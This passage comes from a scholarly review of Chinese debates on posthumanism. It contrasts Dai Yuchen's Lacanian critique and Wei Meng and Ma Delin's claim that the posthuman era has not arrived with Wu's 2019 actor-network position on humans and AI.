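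Dai Yuchen, a colleague at Wu's School, approached the same topic through psychoanalysis. In *Technological Singularity and Its Limitations*, Dai (2024) sorts ideas about the posthuman into three kinds, distinguished partly by where he puts the hyphen: "transhuman-ism", "posthuman-ism" and "post-humanism". The last is presumably a departure from humanism as a doctrine and need not involve a new kind of being. Dai then criticises these ideas by drawing on Lacan and Žižek. For them, the subject is "negative" because it is defined by a lack rather than by a positive quality such as intelligence. Dai calls this subject the solid core that can still exist after we have fallen into the singularity, and his Chinese phrase for the fall is the title of Wu's 2021 book.

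The criticism applies to Wu in particular, whether or not Dai had him in mind. In 2019 Wu drew on Lacan, for whom the lack sets speaking beings apart from everything else, and also on Latour and Barad, who give humans no such special position. He could say that Lacan also removed the human from the centre, since the Lacanian self comes from outside. That would bring the two sides closer, but he would still have to explain whether a language model, which is made almost entirely of other people's words, lacks anything.

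### Has the posthuman era arrived?

Some of the doubts come from researchers sympathetic to posthumanism. Cadman, Tanner and Pang (2025), in *Humanism strikes back?*, observe that posthumanist scholars seem to have welcomed generative AI because it might unsettle humanist ideas, and they question this early enthusiasm. Their doubt is reasonable, because a chatbot can weaken the belief that only humans use language while also giving a few companies more power over everyone else.

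Wei Meng and Ma Delin, who work at two universities in Xi'an, go further in *An Investigation of Cyborg's Survival from the Perspective of Technological Phenomenology* (2026) and argue that the posthuman era has not arrived. They do not name Wu, but criticize a general habit among scholars of declaring new eras. They accept "posthuman" as a way of thinking about where technology is leading, but object to adding "era" because the word implies that the change is complete. They say it would be complete only if technology had transformed daily life and philosophers had rethought what existence is.

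On daily life, they point to the Rabbit R1, a 2024 AI gadget that did little more than a phone's voice assistant, and to driverless taxis in Beijing and Wuhan, which drew safety complaints and boycotts by taxi drivers. On existence, they argue that virtual spaces are still metaphors rather than places where people live, and that AI systems are not subjects. Chatbots that imitate dead relatives sound mechanical when a conversation calls for a white lie or a tactful change of subject. More basically, an AI system runs on instructions, so its purposes are those of the people who use it.

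The journal received the paper in May 2025 and published it in June 2026, by which time some of its examples were dated. AI agents now work for hours towards a goal and choose most of the steps themselves, so the R1 is a poor example of the technology. The point about purposes holds up better, since a person usually still sets the goal, but it is weaker than it was because an agent that chooses its own intermediate aims does more than carry out instructions.

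The argument has only limited force against Wu. In 2019 he wrote of a "coming" posthuman condition, so he was not claiming that it had arrived. Wei and Ma also come very close to Wu's network when they concede that people who write with a language model are no longer its absolute masters and become one module in a larger system. They call this a symmetrical relation between humans and technology and cite Latour for the idea of redistributing humanism.

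Their paper does expose an ambiguity in Wu's position. If Latour is right, humans have depended on non-human actors since the first stone tools, and posthumanism has no starting date. AI then makes that dependence easier to see, and no gadget or taxi could be evidence against it. If Wu means that AI is creating a new condition, evidence about how people live is relevant, and he would have to say what has changed. The 2019 paper seems to need both claims, since actor-network theory supports the first and the anxiety of Chinese parents could only illustrate the second.

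Wei and Ma also differ from Wu over what to do. They fear that constant self-enhancement weakens the imagination and the body, and recommend slowing down. They think nostalgic internet styles such as vaporwave, which reuses the look and sound of old computers and pop music, can help. In 2019, Wu proposed redesigning education so that machines have a recognised place in it.
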